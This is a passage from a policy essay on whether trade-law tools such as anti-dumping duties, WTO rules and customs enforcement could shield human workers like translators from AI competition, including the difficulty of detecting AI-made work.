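### The case for the present system

Liu is more favourable to the anti-dumping process than these results might suggest. He conducted 45 interviews with trade lawyers, officials, industry representatives and others, and compiled records of American cases from 2002 onwards. Many of his interviewees preferred anti-dumping and countervailing cases to other trade measures because politicians have less control over them. Officials must base their decisions on a detailed written record, and courts check whether substantial evidence supports a duty. Petitioners often win but not always, as about 69% of the investigations begun between 2002 and 2023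 ended in a finding of injury.

The Commission has six members, no more than three from either party, who serve staggered nine-year terms. A former member told Liu that this gives it a "strong immune system" against capture. However, a tied vote counts as a finding of injury, which favours the industry seeking protection. Peter Navarro, a White House adviser, tried to influence Commerce Department cases during the first Trump administration. Two lawyers said that staff followed their usual safeguard of recording such contacts in the case file, but Bown and colleagues report that in 2017 the department reversed its position in one case after Navarro sent it a recommendation.

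Over half of Liu's interviewees were lawyers with long experience of these cases, and he acknowledges that lawyers tend to like procedures that give them an important role. They would also notice interference in a particular case more easily than the kind of slight bias across hundreds of cases that the statistical studies measure. The process can therefore be much less political than a presidential decision and still favour well-connected industries.

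Court rulings also protect buyers only until the law changes. In 2011 an appeals court ruled that the government could not impose countervailing duties on imports from non-market economies such as China. A petitioners' lawyer told Liu that his side "immediately went to the Hill", and Congress changed the law to allow the duties. Another lawyer said the steel industry often seeks amendments to reverse cases it has lost.

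Liu's best argument is that the alternatives may be worse. If the president decides who gets protection, an industry needs access to the White House, which few small producers have. By contrast, anti-dumping petitioners since 2002 have included makers of mattresses, paper plates and preserved mushrooms. But about 55% of petitioners were linked to steel or chemicals, and about 43% had brought a case before.

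### Who would bring a case against AI?

In steel, owners and workers both want less foreign competition, so they can bring a case together, but with AI, the employer is often the one replacing the workers. American law allows unions and groups of workers to file petitions, and the United Steelworkers was the most active petitioner in Liu's data. But only 14 of the 531 different petitioners were unions.

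A union can win trade protection without employers. In 2009 the United Steelworkers alone brought a case against Chinese tyre imports, at a time when some American tyre companies were making tyres in China themselves. President Obama imposed duties, but they may not have saved any jobs, so giving workers the right to bring a case does not ensure that the resulting duties will help them.

The tyre case was a safeguard, but in an anti-dumping case employers could make it much harder for workers to bring a petition. Supporters of the petition must account for at least a quarter of domestic output, and if a firm's managers and workers disagree, the Commerce Department counts the firm's output as neither for nor against. Suppose translation agencies produce 80% of a country's translations and freelancers produce the rest. If the agencies' staff support a petition but their managers oppose it,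 the agencies' 80% does not count as support. Even if all the freelancers support it, their 20% is less than the required quarter, so the case cannot begin.

Measuring support by output is also flawed because automation produces a lot with few people. If 1,000 illustrators each make 100 pictures a year and one automated studio makes 900,000, the illustrators account for only 10% of the pictures. A law meant to protect livelihoods would have to count people or hours of work instead. It would also need a minimum income from the occupation, so that people who rarely worked in it could not decide the result.

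Since 2018 the European Union has allowed trade unions to submit complaints jointly with producers or to support producers' complaints, but the producers can still withdraw them. This arrangement would be of little use to workers whose employer wants to automate.

Freelancers would also struggle to pay for a case. Liu's interviewees put the cost at $1 million to $3 million. If 10,000 translators shared a $2 million bill, each would pay $200, which would be well worth paying if the duty raised each translator's income by $3,000 a year. But a translator who didn't contribute would gain the same $3,000 if the others paid. If only 1,000 contributed, each would owe $2,000, with no guarantee of winning.

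Rehbein and Lenway found in *Determining an Industry's Political Effectiveness with the U.S. International Trade Commission* that industries that could organise relatively easily were able to secure favourable rulings. Among people competing with AI, this pattern would favour actors and writers with strong unions, and professions such as law and medicine. Translators and illustrators who work alone would be at a disadvantage even if they had lost more income.

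Officials could open cases for people who cannot afford to, but the US Commerce Department opened only two anti-dumping and countervailing investigations on its own initiative between 2002 and 2023. In both, the industry had already drafted a petition and agreed to argue the case. Freelancers would need a public office with its own budget and the power to collect evidence from AI companies. Such an office could be captured too, but without one the people with the least money would probably never bring a case.

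### AI companies and licensed professions

American AI companies would find it much easier to use such a law. A few of them supply most American AI, so together they could meet the support threshold, and they could easily afford a $3 million legal bill. They would complain about cheaper Chinese models. They could define the product as AI services, which would leave human translators out of the case.

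Suppose Chinese companies have 20% of a $10 billion market for AI services, and a duty moves half of their sales to American AI companies. The American companies gain $1 billion a year in sales. Customers pay more, and the translators politicians mentioned when they passed the law get no extra work.

OpenAI has already asked for restrictions on Chinese competitors, though not through a dumping case. In proposals to the US government in March 2025, it described DeepSeek as state-subsidised and suggested restricting the use of Chinese models, citing privacy and security. Those concerns may be justified, but the restrictions would also remove cheaper competitors. A law meant to protect human work could guard against AI companies using it to block rivals by letting them submit evidence but not file petitions, and by requiring proof that a duty would bring work back to people.

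Licensed professions pose a different problem, because they often have good arguments for limiting who may do their work. A wrong medical diagnosis can kill someone, and patients can't easily judge a diagnosis. But a profession can use the same arguments to protect its prices.

In North Carolina, practising dentists held six of the eight seats on the state dental board. When other businesses began offering cheaper teeth whitening, dentists complained, mostly about the low prices rather than harm to customers. The board sent at least 47 letters telling people to stop. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that the board was not exempt from competition law, because dentists controlled it and the state was not actively supervising them.

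Lawyers or doctors who could impose duties on AI advice would face the same temptation, and their clients are often poorer than they are. If a duty added $100 to the price of a million tax returns a year and the money went to 5,000 accountants, each accountant would receive $20,000 a year. A government could reserve protection for occupations with low or middling pay and leave safety to a separate regulator. The professions would object, fairly, that junior lawyers and accountants can be badly paid too, so it might be better to cap each person's gain than to exclude whole occupations.

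### Weighing the harm to buyers

European anti-dumping law, unlike American law, requires officials to consider the interests of producers, business users and consumers together, and lets them refuse a duty if they clearly conclude that it is against the interest of the European Union as a whole. They seldom do so. The law requires them to give special weight to correcting the effects of dumping, and buyers still have to come forward with evidence, which they have little reason to do when each loses only a small amount.

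Australia has tried to help industries that use products subject to trade duties. According to the Mercatus Center, the country's Productivity Commission recommended in 2009 that the government avoid duties that were ineffective or unreasonably costly for these industries. In 2011 the government announced support to help them take part in investigations, but it did not adopt the public-interest test the commission wanted.

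American presidents may consider the national interest in safeguard cases, and they have been much more willing to refuse. Liu reports that between 1975 and 2024 they declined to act in 14 of the 43 global safeguard cases in which the Commission had found injury and recommended a remedy. Under a separate safeguard against Chinese goods, the Commission found injury five times, but only the tyre case led to duties. President George W. Bush refused the other four, saying that duties were not in the national economic interest.

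These refusals protected buyers, but producers suspected that importers had lobbied harder. A lawyer in one of the Chinese cases told Liu that the US Trade Representative's office met importers but told his side that a meeting was unnecessary. If officials weigh buyers' interests without having to publish their calculations, importers rather than producers can therefore capture the process.

The Mercatus Center proposes a stricter test, under which the Commission would have to find that a duty benefits the protected industry at least as much as it costs the industries and people who use the product. For AI, the result would depend heavily on what other work people could find. In the earlier translation example, moving a job from AI back to a person costs the buyer an extra $0.08 a word. The translator receives $0.10 a word but gives up what she could have earned in the same time. If that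 is $0.05, she gains only $0.05 and the duty fails the test. It passes only if she could have earned $0.02 or less.

This is a reasonable way to separate people who need protection from people who can move to other work. But it gives a dollar lost by a large company the same weight as a dollar lost by a translator who cannot pay her rent. A government that cared more about the translator could, for example, count her dollar as two, as long as it chose the weight before it knew who would petition.

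### When the duty ends and where the money goes

Exporters often don't bother to contest the five-yearly reviews of anti-dumping duties. One lawyer told Liu that after winning a case, "we can have orders until our grandkids are gone". American anti-dumping duties last 12 years on average. At the end of October 2025, the United States had 783 anti-dumping and countervailing orders in force. Of these, 282 were more than ten years old, including 149 that were more than twenty.

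Reviews are more likely to end a duty when someone in the importing country gains from its removal. Bown, Erbahar and Zanardi (2021), in *Global value chains and the removal of trade protection*, found that rich countries were more likely to remove a duty when the foreign product contained more of their own parts and services. The firms supplying those parts and services had a reason to want the duty removed. Business users of AI would have a similar reason to oppose renewing a duty on it, and the largest could afford to do so.

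In a standard review, officials keep a duty in place if dumping and injury would probably continue or return without it. Under that test, an AI duty benchmarked to the cost of human work would be almost permanent, because AI is likely to stay cheaper than people. A fixed end date, like the eight-year limit on most safeguards, would be harder to evade than a review, though Congress could always pass a new law.

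A government could also pay the revenue to workers who have lost their jobs. The Byrd Amendment shows how this could go wrong, since its payments gave firms a reason to keep a duty going. If the payments were fixed, went only to people who had left the occupation, and ended after perhaps three years, fewer people would have an income that depended on renewing the duty. Workers would have to qualify whether or not they had supported the petition. The WTO might object less to this than it did to the Byrd Amendment, because the money would not finance the exporters' competitors, but that would be uncertain without a ruling.

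The money available for displaced workers would depend on how much AI work customers kept buying. Suppose customers buy 10 billion words of foreign AI translation a year at $0.02 a word. If a 30% duty did not change how much they bought, it would raise $60 million, enough to pay $12,000 each to 5,000 displaced translators. A 400% duty would drive away most of those customers and might raise very little. The payments would therefore be largest when the duty had not brought work back, which is also when translators would need them most.

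## Would trade law let governments treat AI-made and human-made output differently?

Even a well-designed duty on AI could break promises a country has already made to its trading partners. Under national treatment, a government may not treat a foreign product worse than a like domestic one. Under most-favoured-nation (MFN) treatment, it must treat like products from every WTO member as well as it treats those from any other country.

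Anti-dumping duties and safeguards let a government restrict imports beyond what its trade commitments normally allow, but AI rarely meets the conditions for using them. A government would therefore usually need some other tax or regulation, which would have to comply with both the national treatment and most-favoured-nation (MFN) rules. These rules protect only like products. If AI translation and human translation are not like products, a government can tax only the AI translation. If they are, that tax may break the rules if it falls mainly on foreign suppliers.

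### Goods that differ only in production method

WTO panels, which give the first ruling in a dispute, decide whether goods are "like" mainly by how closely they compete. They consider the goods' physical properties, uses and customs classification, and what buyers think of them. A robot-sewn shirt and an identical hand-sewn one could differ only on the last point, and only if enough buyers cared whether a person had sewn them.

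In the early 1990s, two trade panels ruled against a US ban on tuna from countries whose fishing fleets killed too many dolphins, reasoning that killing dolphins does not change the tuna. Governments never adopted either ruling, but many lawyers concluded that trade law gave no weight to how a product was made.

A later dispute, *US–Tuna II*, left governments more room. It concerned the American "dolphin-safe" label, which sellers could not use if crews had caught the tuna by encircling dolphins with nets, as Mexico's fleet did in the eastern Pacific. The panel treated Mexican tuna and other countries' tuna as like products. Mexico won in 2012 because the United States was strict about this method and lax about dangers to dolphins in other fisheries, not because the label depended on a fishing method. The United States tightened the rules for those other fisheries, and in 2018 the Appellate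 Body accepted the label.

A government could probably reserve a "made by people" label for hand-sewn shirts in the same way, if it inspected domestic workshops as strictly as foreign ones. Mexico's case came under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, and Chen thinks the "legitimate regulatory distinctions" it allows might include one between AI that replaces workers and AI that assists them. But a label does not change the price of a robot-sewn shirt. A tax could, but taxes on goods come under the GATT, where the *Tuna* ruling is less helpful.

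Under the GATT, a tax on all shirts made by automation can break the national treatment rule if it falls mostly on imports. In 2005 a panel ruled against Mexico's 20% tax on soft drinks containing any sweetener except cane sugar. The tax applied to Mexican drinks too, but nearly all the sweetener Mexico produced was cane sugar, while the sweetener it imported from the United States was mostly corn syrup.

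Suppose machines sew 90% of a country's imported shirts but only 20% of its domestic ones. A tax on machine-sewn shirts would then closely resemble Mexico's tax. Foreign exporters would have a weaker complaint if machines also sewed most of the domestic shirts, but the tax would then have fewer tailors left to protect.

*EC–Seal Products* shows how an exemption can put an otherwise justifiable ban in breach of trade law. In 2009 the European Union banned the sale of seal products because its public objected to cruel hunts, but it exempted products from traditional Inuit hunts. Nearly all of Greenland's seal products qualified, while most of Canada's and Norway's did not, so the rules broke the MFN requirement. In 2014 the Appellate Body accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public morals, one of the GATT's general exceptions. But a measure that relies on an exception must not discriminate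 arbitrarily, and the EU's did, because Inuit hunts can be cruel too and the EU had done more to help Greenland's Inuit use the exemption than to help Canada's. The EU lost the case, then changed the exemption and kept the ban.

A safeguard on shirts that exempted hand-sewn ones would face similar complaints. The exemption might mostly benefit Bangladesh, and exporters with automated factories would argue that it favoured one country's like products over another's. The government would have a better defence if it let workshops in any country qualify and made it equally easy for all of them to prove that their shirts were hand-sewn.

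### Old promises about services

For services, each country lists the markets it has agreed to open. Most countries wrote their lists in the 1990s, and Chen argues that many of those promises now cover AI. His main authority is *US–Gambling*, in which Antigua challenged American laws against online betting. The United States had opened its market for "other recreational services (except sporting)" and argued unsuccessfully that it had never meant to include gambling. The panel also found that a promise about cross-border supply covers "all means of delivery, whether by mail, telephone, Internet etc.", unless the country has said otherwise. Chen calls this technological neutrality. By his reasoning, a country that opened its translation market before AI translation existed has probably opened it to AI too.

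A government could reply that the *Gambling* case concerned how a service reaches the customer, such as by internet instead of telephone, whereas AI replaces the person who performs it. That difference is real, and no WTO ruling has settled whether it matters. But Chen's reading seems more likely, because a country that listed "translation services" without saying that a person must do the translating would have a hard time adding that condition now.

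The government would then have to argue that human and AI services are not "like" services. As with goods, this depends mostly on whether they compete. Chen's own examples suggest that they often do, because clients can get a usable text from either a translator or an AI tool, and many translators use such tools themselves.

Chen's main example is a "human-first" rule for call centres. Human agents must handle every customer, and AI may only assist them under their supervision. A foreign company that sells a fully automated system could complain that the rule favours suppliers of assistive AI. Suppose the assistive software comes mostly from India and the automated systems mostly from the United States. The American government could bring an MFN claim, arguing that the two products compete for the same call centres and that the Indian one gets better treatment. The importing country would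 answer that it would reject a fully automated Indian system too. Chen leaves the result open, since it depends on whether the two kinds of AI are legally "like".

The human-first rule has another weakness, which would remain even if everyone agreed that AI and human agents were completely different. In the *Gambling* case, the Appellate Body treated the ban on online supply as a quota of zero, which a country may not set in a market it has fully opened. If AI counts as another way of supplying customer service, a country that banned it would break its commitment to open the market. A tax sets no quota, so only the rules against discrimination would apply to it.

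One of governments' two safer options is to require a qualified person to take responsibility for the work, as many countries do in law and medicine. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Trade Governance*, Liu and Lin (2020) chose "robot lawyers" as one of four subjects on which countries' different approaches to AI would test the WTO. A licensing rule is easier to defend because its purpose is to protect clients, but it does nothing for occupations that need no licence, such as illustration.

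The other option is to withdraw the old promise and compensate the countries harmed by the withdrawal. The United States set out to do this for gambling after losing a trade dispute over it, offering some trading partners better access to other service markets. This is lawful but slow, and a country would have to bargain over each service that AI affects.

### Declaring human and AI output unlike

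Chen would have WTO members formally agree that worker-replacing AI and worker-assisting AI are not "like" products or services, which would remove much of this uncertainty. Human services would also count as unlike AI services "where appropriate". A country could then tax automated translation heavily even if all of it came from abroad and all the human translators were its own citizens.

But translators need protection only because clients are willing to buy AI translation instead, and that willingness is the main evidence that the two are like products. Chen acknowledges that this is a problem under the current rules. In Indonesia, so many smokers switched to hand-rolled cigarettes when the tax gap widened that it would be hard to argue that the two kinds do not compete. Similarly, the more buyers a tax moves from AI to people, the stronger the evidence that it discriminates between like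 products.

WTO members can adopt a binding interpretation by a three-quarters majority, or about 125 governments, but they may not use one to bypass the treaties' amendment process. The United States or China could argue that calling two closely competing products "unlike" does this. Other governments might also want their own exceptions. For example, a rich country could propose that goods from low-wage factories are unlike its own.

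The declaration could also hurt the people it is meant to help. Translators would need a ruling that AI and human translations are "like" to bring an anti-dumping case, so a general declaration that they are not would leave translators without standing. Members could limit the declaration to taxes and regulations, since "like" already has somewhat different meanings in different WTO agreements. But foreign AI would still be "like" domestic AI, so a government could not use the declaration to tax an American chatbot and spare a local one.

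### Is protecting work a matter of public morals?

Chen also wants the public morals exception to cover measures that protect "workers from machines —not industries from trade". The case law gives him some support. WTO judges let governments decide, within limits, what their public considers right and wrong. In *Seal Products*, the moral objection was to how the goods were produced. In a 2017 case over Brazilian tax breaks, a panel even accepted that narrowing the gap in access to digital technology could be a matter of public morals.

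Brazil lost anyway, because it could have pursued the same aim with less harm to trade. The requirement to choose the less harmful option is the greatest obstacle to Chen's proposal. The EU could not have dealt with its public's objection to cruelty by paying compensation, because the hunts would have continued. But if the wrong done to a translator is that she loses her income, a government can replace that income without restricting imports.

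A government could argue that work has a moral value beyond the pay. The argument is serious, but the government would have to explain why it lets its own companies automate. India could make the argument more credibly than most countries, because its handloom law also stops domestic power looms from making the textiles reserved for handlooms. A country that taxed foreign AI while subsidising its own would almost certainly fail with this argument.

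The GATT also has a specific exception for goods made by prisoners, so its drafters had thought about how producers treat labour. That makes it harder to argue that the general words "public morals" cover ordinary job losses.

For services, the same exception covers public order as well as public morals, but only when there is "a genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. Mass unemployment could plausibly qualify, though a fall in the number of translators could not. A government probably couldn't rely on the exception until the damage was severe.

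### The lapsed ban on duties on electronic transmissions

Until 2026, governments had another reason not to charge customs duties on AI services. In 1998 WTO members declared that they would continue their practice of "not imposing customs duties on electronic transmissions". They renewed this ban, known as the e-commerce moratorium, roughly every two years, apart from lapses after failed conferences in 1999 and 2003. Jose (2026) explains in *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy*, a report for the International Institute for Sustainable Development, that the moratorium was a political promise that no country could enforce through a WTO dispute.

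WTO members never agreed on what counted as an electronic transmission under the ban on customs duties. India and South Africa argued that the ban covered only the signal, so a government could charge duty on the film or software it carried. Australia, Canada, Japan and others thought it covered the content too. An intermediate reading included products that people once bought in physical form, such as films and books, but not services. An AI translation delivered online would be duty-free under the broadest reading but probably not under the other two.

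In 2018, Indonesia created a customs category for software and other downloads, but it set the duty at zero. No WTO member ever charged a duty on electronic transmissions. Jose thinks this was probably due more to practical difficulties than to the ban on such duties.

By then many developing countries had turned against the ban. Products that had once crossed borders as discs and books were moving online, where these countries could not tax them at customs, and some wanted duties to protect young digital companies. Supporters of the ban replied that duties would raise little money and make digital services more expensive for every business that used them.

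The ban lapsed at the end of March 2026, after a ministerial conference in Cameroon. In its *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), the Office of the US Trade Representative blames Brazil and Turkey for blocking an extension to the end of 2030. According to Jose, the two countries were willing to extend the ban by two years, which the United States considered too short. Turkey said in May that it would not block a temporary extension. But the WTO's General Council, which includes all members, met in October without reaching a decision, as Law360 reported in *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. As of early December 2026, members had not restored the ban.

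Many governments have made the same promise elsewhere:

- **The Agreement on Electronic Commerce.** Its 67 participants, about 40% of WTO members, have agreed not to charge these duties on each other and plan to apply the agreement under interim arrangements. Other members have stopped it from becoming part of WTO law. The United States insists that it is "not a WTO agreement", according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026).
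- **A joint statement by 23 members.** They circulated it on April 2, according to the ICC (2026), an international business association. Jose reports that they promised not to charge each other duties from May 8.
- **Agreements with the United States.** USTR says it has commitments from dozens of countries, including nearly all major American trading partners, not to tax American transmissions. Indonesia has agreed to abolish its customs category for downloads.
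- **Regional and digital trade agreements.** Examples include the EU's agreement with Singapore, one between New Zealand, Chile, Singapore and South Korea, and an African protocol that covers digital products originating in its member countries.

Most of the newer promises cover content as well as the signal, which makes them broader than the original ban as some countries understood it. Jose warns that the joint statement and some of the American deals may also be stricter, with no general exceptions. If so, a government that had signed one of them could not use the public morals argument to escape it, even if WTO members adopted Chen's proposal.

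### What the lapse permits

A country that has made none of these other promises can now charge a customs duty on foreign AI services without breaking the old ban. It must still charge every WTO member the same rate, unless a trade agreement allows it to favour some members. It must also keep its promises about particular services. Where it has promised national treatment, a customs duty is hard to reconcile with that promise because it applies only to imports. The table applies these rules to translation.

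| Measure | Country that has made no promises about translation | Country that has fully opened its translation market |
|---|---|---|
| Customs duty on foreign AI translation | Now allowed | Probably forbidden, because domestic suppliers do not pay it |
| Equal tax on foreign and domestic AI translation | Allowed | Depends on likeness and on whether foreign suppliers pay most of it |
| Ban on all AI translation | Allowed | Probably forbidden, as a quota of zero |

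The lapse changed only the first row, and mainly for countries that had made no promises about translation. Many developing countries have made relatively few promises about services supplied from abroad, so they gained the most freedom. But they may find that freedom hardest to use, because a duty on digital services is difficult to collect, as the next section explains.

### When a government acts anyway

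A government that breaks these rules may never face a final WTO ruling. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of judges. A country that loses before a panel can appeal anyway, and the case then stays unresolved. The EU, China, Brazil, Japan and others have agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration, but the United States and India have not joined.

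A quick repair of the WTO's dispute system looks unlikely. At the end of 2025, the General Council chair said positions on reforming it had "not shifted dramatically", according to a WTO news item republished by a Shanghai university (SUFE's *Members review possible deliverables for MC14 at final 2025 General Council meeting*). In October 2026, members were still calling for the wider reform talks to move from process to substance, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026). The United States also repeated that it wants to reform the MFN rule.

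Even a final ruling can do little for a small country, because the WTO limits retaliation to the harm the complaining country has suffered. After Antigua won the *Gambling* case, arbitrators let it retaliate by $21 million a year, far too little to make the United States change its laws.

The United States has often retaliated, or threatened to, without waiting for a WTO ruling. Section 301 of its Trade Act of 1974 lets the US Trade Representative (USTR) investigate foreign practices and respond with tariffs. One of its main targets has been digital services taxes, which governments charge on the revenue of large technology companies, most of them American. USTR's *Section 301 Investigations* lists cases begun in 2019 and 2020 against such taxes in 11 jurisdictions. In June 2021 the United States announced 25% tariffs on goods from Austria, India, Italy, Spain, Turkey and the United Kingdom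 and immediately suspended them, as the fishing industry site Saving Seafood (2021) reported.

President Trump went much further on June 26, 2026. He threatened "a 100% tariff on any and all goods" from any country that imposed a digital services tax on American companies, and said the tariff would override existing trade deals (Xinhua, *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax*, 2026). The EU had ratified its trade deal with the United States the day before, and it did not back down (Stan, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*, 2026). In July Trump said the United States would investigate the EU over its fines on American technology companies (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*).

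Trump said the 100% tariff would take effect immediately, but it isn't clear which law would allow that. The Supreme Court had ruled in February that he could not use emergency powers for tariffs, and Section 301 requires an investigation first. The investigation into Brazil took about a year. It ended with a 25% tariff in July 2026, with exemptions for certain goods, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974*. Covington's *Current and Forthcoming Section 301 Trade Actions by the Trump Administration* (2026) lists digital trade and electronic payments among the American complaints, but also ethanol, corruption and illegal deforestation, which makes the case weaker evidence of retaliation over digital policy.

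A levy on AI subscriptions would probably provoke the same response as a digital services tax, because American companies sell most of the leading models. Suppose a small country buys $500 million of American AI services a year and sells the United States $10 billion of goods. A 30% levy would raise at most $150 million a year, while a 25% American tariff on the country's goods would cost up to $2.5 billion. American buyers might pay most of that, but if they cut their purchases by a tenth, the country's exporters would lose $1 billion in sales.

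The country could lower the risk by taxing all AI services at the same rate, including those of its own companies, and by acting with its neighbours. Neither step would be certain to remove the risk. More than a dozen countries already have digital services taxes, and the United States has continued to threaten them.

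## How could duties on AI-made output be enforced across borders?

A government willing to risk American retaliation would still have to collect the duty. Customs services struggle to collect duties even on steel nails and mattresses, which they can count and weigh. For AI-made output, they would also need to know how it was made, often with nothing at the border to inspect.

### How importers avoid ordinary duties

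Circumvention means avoiding a duty by rerouting, relabelling or slightly altering a product. Some of it is fraud. Drake reviewed 45 American cases, decided between 2021 and early 2024, in which customs officials found that importers had evaded anti-dumping or countervailing duties. All but one concerned Chinese products, from coat hangers to kitchen cabinets. Importers had shipped goods through third countries, described them as something else, understated their value or failed to declare Chinese parts. Other importers stay within the wording of the duty, for example by having a nearly finished product assembled in another country. Officials can extend the duty to cover such products, but they seldom do so retroactively.

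Rerouting is hard to measure because factories also move for honest reasons. After the United States raised tariffs on China in 2018, Vietnam bought more from China and sold more to the United States. In *Exports in Disguise?*, Iyoha, Malesky and colleagues (2025) found that 16.5% of Vietnam's exports to the United States in 2021 were types of product that had entered from China and left for the United States within the same three months. This measure can overcount rerouting, because one company might import Chinese lamps for local shops while another makes lamps for export. Counting only products that entered and left through the same province cut the share to 6.5%, and counting only those that passed through a single firm cut it to 1.7%. Iyoha and colleagues prefer the provincial figure, worth about $6.3 billion, because neighbouring firms can divide the work of importing and relabelling.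 In *Just passing through?*, Zou and Gong (2026) found that both rerouting and real processing in Vietnam grew, although many of the extra parts that firms bought locally contained Chinese components.

Estimates for all countries vary even more. The five reviewed in the White House's *The Great Transshipment Scam* (2026) range from about $40 billion to $303 billion of goods a year. The highest counts all trade that might have been rerouted from China, and the report concedes that some of the shift away from China is legitimate. According to ThePrint, China also reported exporting $112 billion more to the United States in 2025 than American customs recorded, a gap that may partly reflect evasion. Federal Reserve researchers attributed nearly two-thirds of such gaps during the first Trump administration to evasion. The same share of the 2025 gap would be about $75 billion, but nobody has shown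 that it still applies. Trade experts told Fortune that the tariffs had encouraged the fraud (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘If your tariff was 0%, there’s no need to commit fraud’*).

Some importers declare their goods honestly but disappear before paying all the duty they owe. In the United States, an importer pays an estimated anti-dumping or countervailing duty when the goods arrive, and officials set the final rate later. For the unpaid bills that government auditors examined, this took about two and a half years on average. By then the importer may have closed or left no working address. *Antidumping and Countervailing Duties* (2019), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, reports that customs had collected $1.6 billion of these later bills for 2001 to 2018, about a quarter of the amount billed, and was still owed $4.5 billion. Including the duties paid on arrival, about 18% of the total was missing.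 Most importers did pay, and 20 importers owed 43% of the debt.

Enforcement has since become more active. In August 2026 American customs said it had uncovered more than $1 billion in evaded duties, a record for the programme (HSToday's *CBP Uncovers Record $1 Billion in Duty Evasion*), though such duties are harder to collect than to find. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes that the agency did not specify the period, though it appears to be about a year.

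An AI duty could avoid the problem of vanishing importers by fixing the final rate at the time of sale, as most countries do for anti-dumping duties. Rerouting would be harder to stop, because a reseller in an untaxed country could buy access to an AI model and resell it within minutes, without having to ship or relabel any goods.

### Telling AI-made work from human-made work

The best AI detectors now rarely flag text written entirely by a person as AI-made. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), a November study that used leading AI models as detectors, found false-positive rates close to zero on 9,687 human-written English documents. If a tax office could rely on that result, it could check a million human translations and make few false accusations.

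People who try to hide their use of AI are much harder to catch. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on summaries of academic papers. Neither flagged any of the originals, which dated from 2013 to 2015, before ChatGPT existed. But the detectors missed more than 96% of the summaries that had been rewritten by AI and then run through a "humanizer", software that disguises AI text. A duty would give sellers good reason to use such software. At the translation prices used earlier, hiding the AI origin of one 10,000-word manual would avoid $800 in duty.

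In the same study, AI lightly polished summaries that people had written. Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of these, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. Whether these flags are mistakes depends on how much AI help a person may use before the work counts as AI-made. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) counts any human text that has passed through an AI model as AI prose, even when the model changed only about 2% of the words. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only above a certain amount of editing. A translator who used AI for light edits could therefore owe the duty under the first definition but not the second.

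Even human editing can change a detector's result. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 academic documents before and after professional editing. Some detectors scored the edited versions as more likely to be AI-made, while others scored them as less likely. If duties depended on these scores, a translator could owe more because she hired a good editor, which would be unfair.

Detectors also need some trace of how a product was made. They can examine a novel's style, but a correct tax return or a shirt looks much the same whoever made it.

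### What labels can prove

AI companies can make detection easier by marking what their models produce. A watermark is a hidden pattern in the words, pixels or sound. A provenance record is a signed note attached to a file, listing the tools that made or changed it. A determined person can remove either one, and provenance records are often lost in ordinary use. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with such a record to eight social media platforms, and only YouTube told viewers anything about its origin. The same year, researchers at the University of Waterloo in Canada showed that a tool called UnMarker could remove more than half of the image watermarks they tested, without using any information about how the watermarks worked.

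Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated text, images, sound and video so that software can recognise them, and to make a means of detection available. The rule has applied to new AI systems since August 2, 2026, and systems already on sale had until December 2 to comply, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act*. The deadline for existing systems passed only days ago, so there is little evidence yet of how well the rule works.

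These rules exist to prevent deception, so they leave out much of what a duty would need to cover. Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) apply the marking requirement to work that mixes human and AI material, but exempt computer code and some technical documents that stay inside a company. They don't require a full history of how a file was made. The law firm Stephenson Harwood also lists AI-generated translations among the exemptions. If so, the European label would not help officials collect a duty on AI translation. The law firm COBALT notes that nobody has to mark content that was in circulation before August 2.

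China has required AI services to label their output since September 2025. They must add a visible label to content that might mislead the public and put a hidden label in the file's data, including a code for the company that produced the content. Online platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users about suspected AI-made content. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the AI company must then keep a record of the request for at least six months. Tax officials might find those records more useful than the labels, because sellers can delete the labels but not the AI company's records.

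Under either system, a label is good evidence that AI was involved, but its absence is only weak evidence that a person did the work. A government could instead tax everything that lacks proof of human authorship. That would catch more AI work, but every translator who did her own work would have to prove it.

### A translator who edits an AI draft

Suppose a translator has AI draft a 10,000-word manual, corrects it and charges $400, instead of the $1,000 she would have charged to translate it from scratch. Officials could decide whether her work is human-made by borrowing from the rules of origin that customs services use for goods with parts from several countries. Many trade agreements require a minimum share of a product's value to come from member countries. The North American agreement that took effect in 2020 set that share at 75% for cars.

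A similar rule for human work would depend on what officials counted.

| What officials count | Human share |
|---|---|
| Her share of the price, if she bought the draft for $200 | 50% |
| Her share of the price, if she made the draft with 39 cents' worth of AI tokens | 99.9% |
| Words she changed (800 of 10,000) | 8% |
| Hours she worked (8, against 25 to translate it from scratch) | 32% |

If the law required 40% human content, she would pass under either price measure but fail if the test counted words changed or hours worked. The price test looks the most objective because it can be checked against invoices, but it becomes easier to pass as AI gets cheaper, regardless of how much the person contributes. Counting changed words would reward her for replacing good phrases with different ones, and only she knows how long she worked. *MixDetect* (2026) proposes a way to measure AI editing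 word by word, which could make the count of changed words more accurate. But even a perfect count would not reflect the value of her work if her most important contribution was noticing a single wrong dosage.

A human-authorship certificate avoids percentages by setting conditions that a work either meets or doesn't. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, introduced a "Human Authored" mark for books in 2025. Writers can use AI for minor help such as checking spelling, but people must have written the text. The translator's manual would fail this test, however carefully she had corrected it. The test is clearer than a percentage, but it would exclude people who had adapted to AI in the way temporary protection is meant to encourage.

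The mark also relies mainly on authors' word. That is reasonable when a false claim brings a little extra goodwill, but less so when it saves $800 a manual. Officials could ask for early drafts or a recording of the typing, but AI can convincingly fake both. Certificates would work better as a voluntary label that some buyers pay extra for than as the basis of a tax.

Taxing AI when someone buys it would be simpler than taxing the finished manual. Nobody would have to decide whether the translator's work was human-made, though she would pay the tax on her own AI tools.

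### Choosing what to tax

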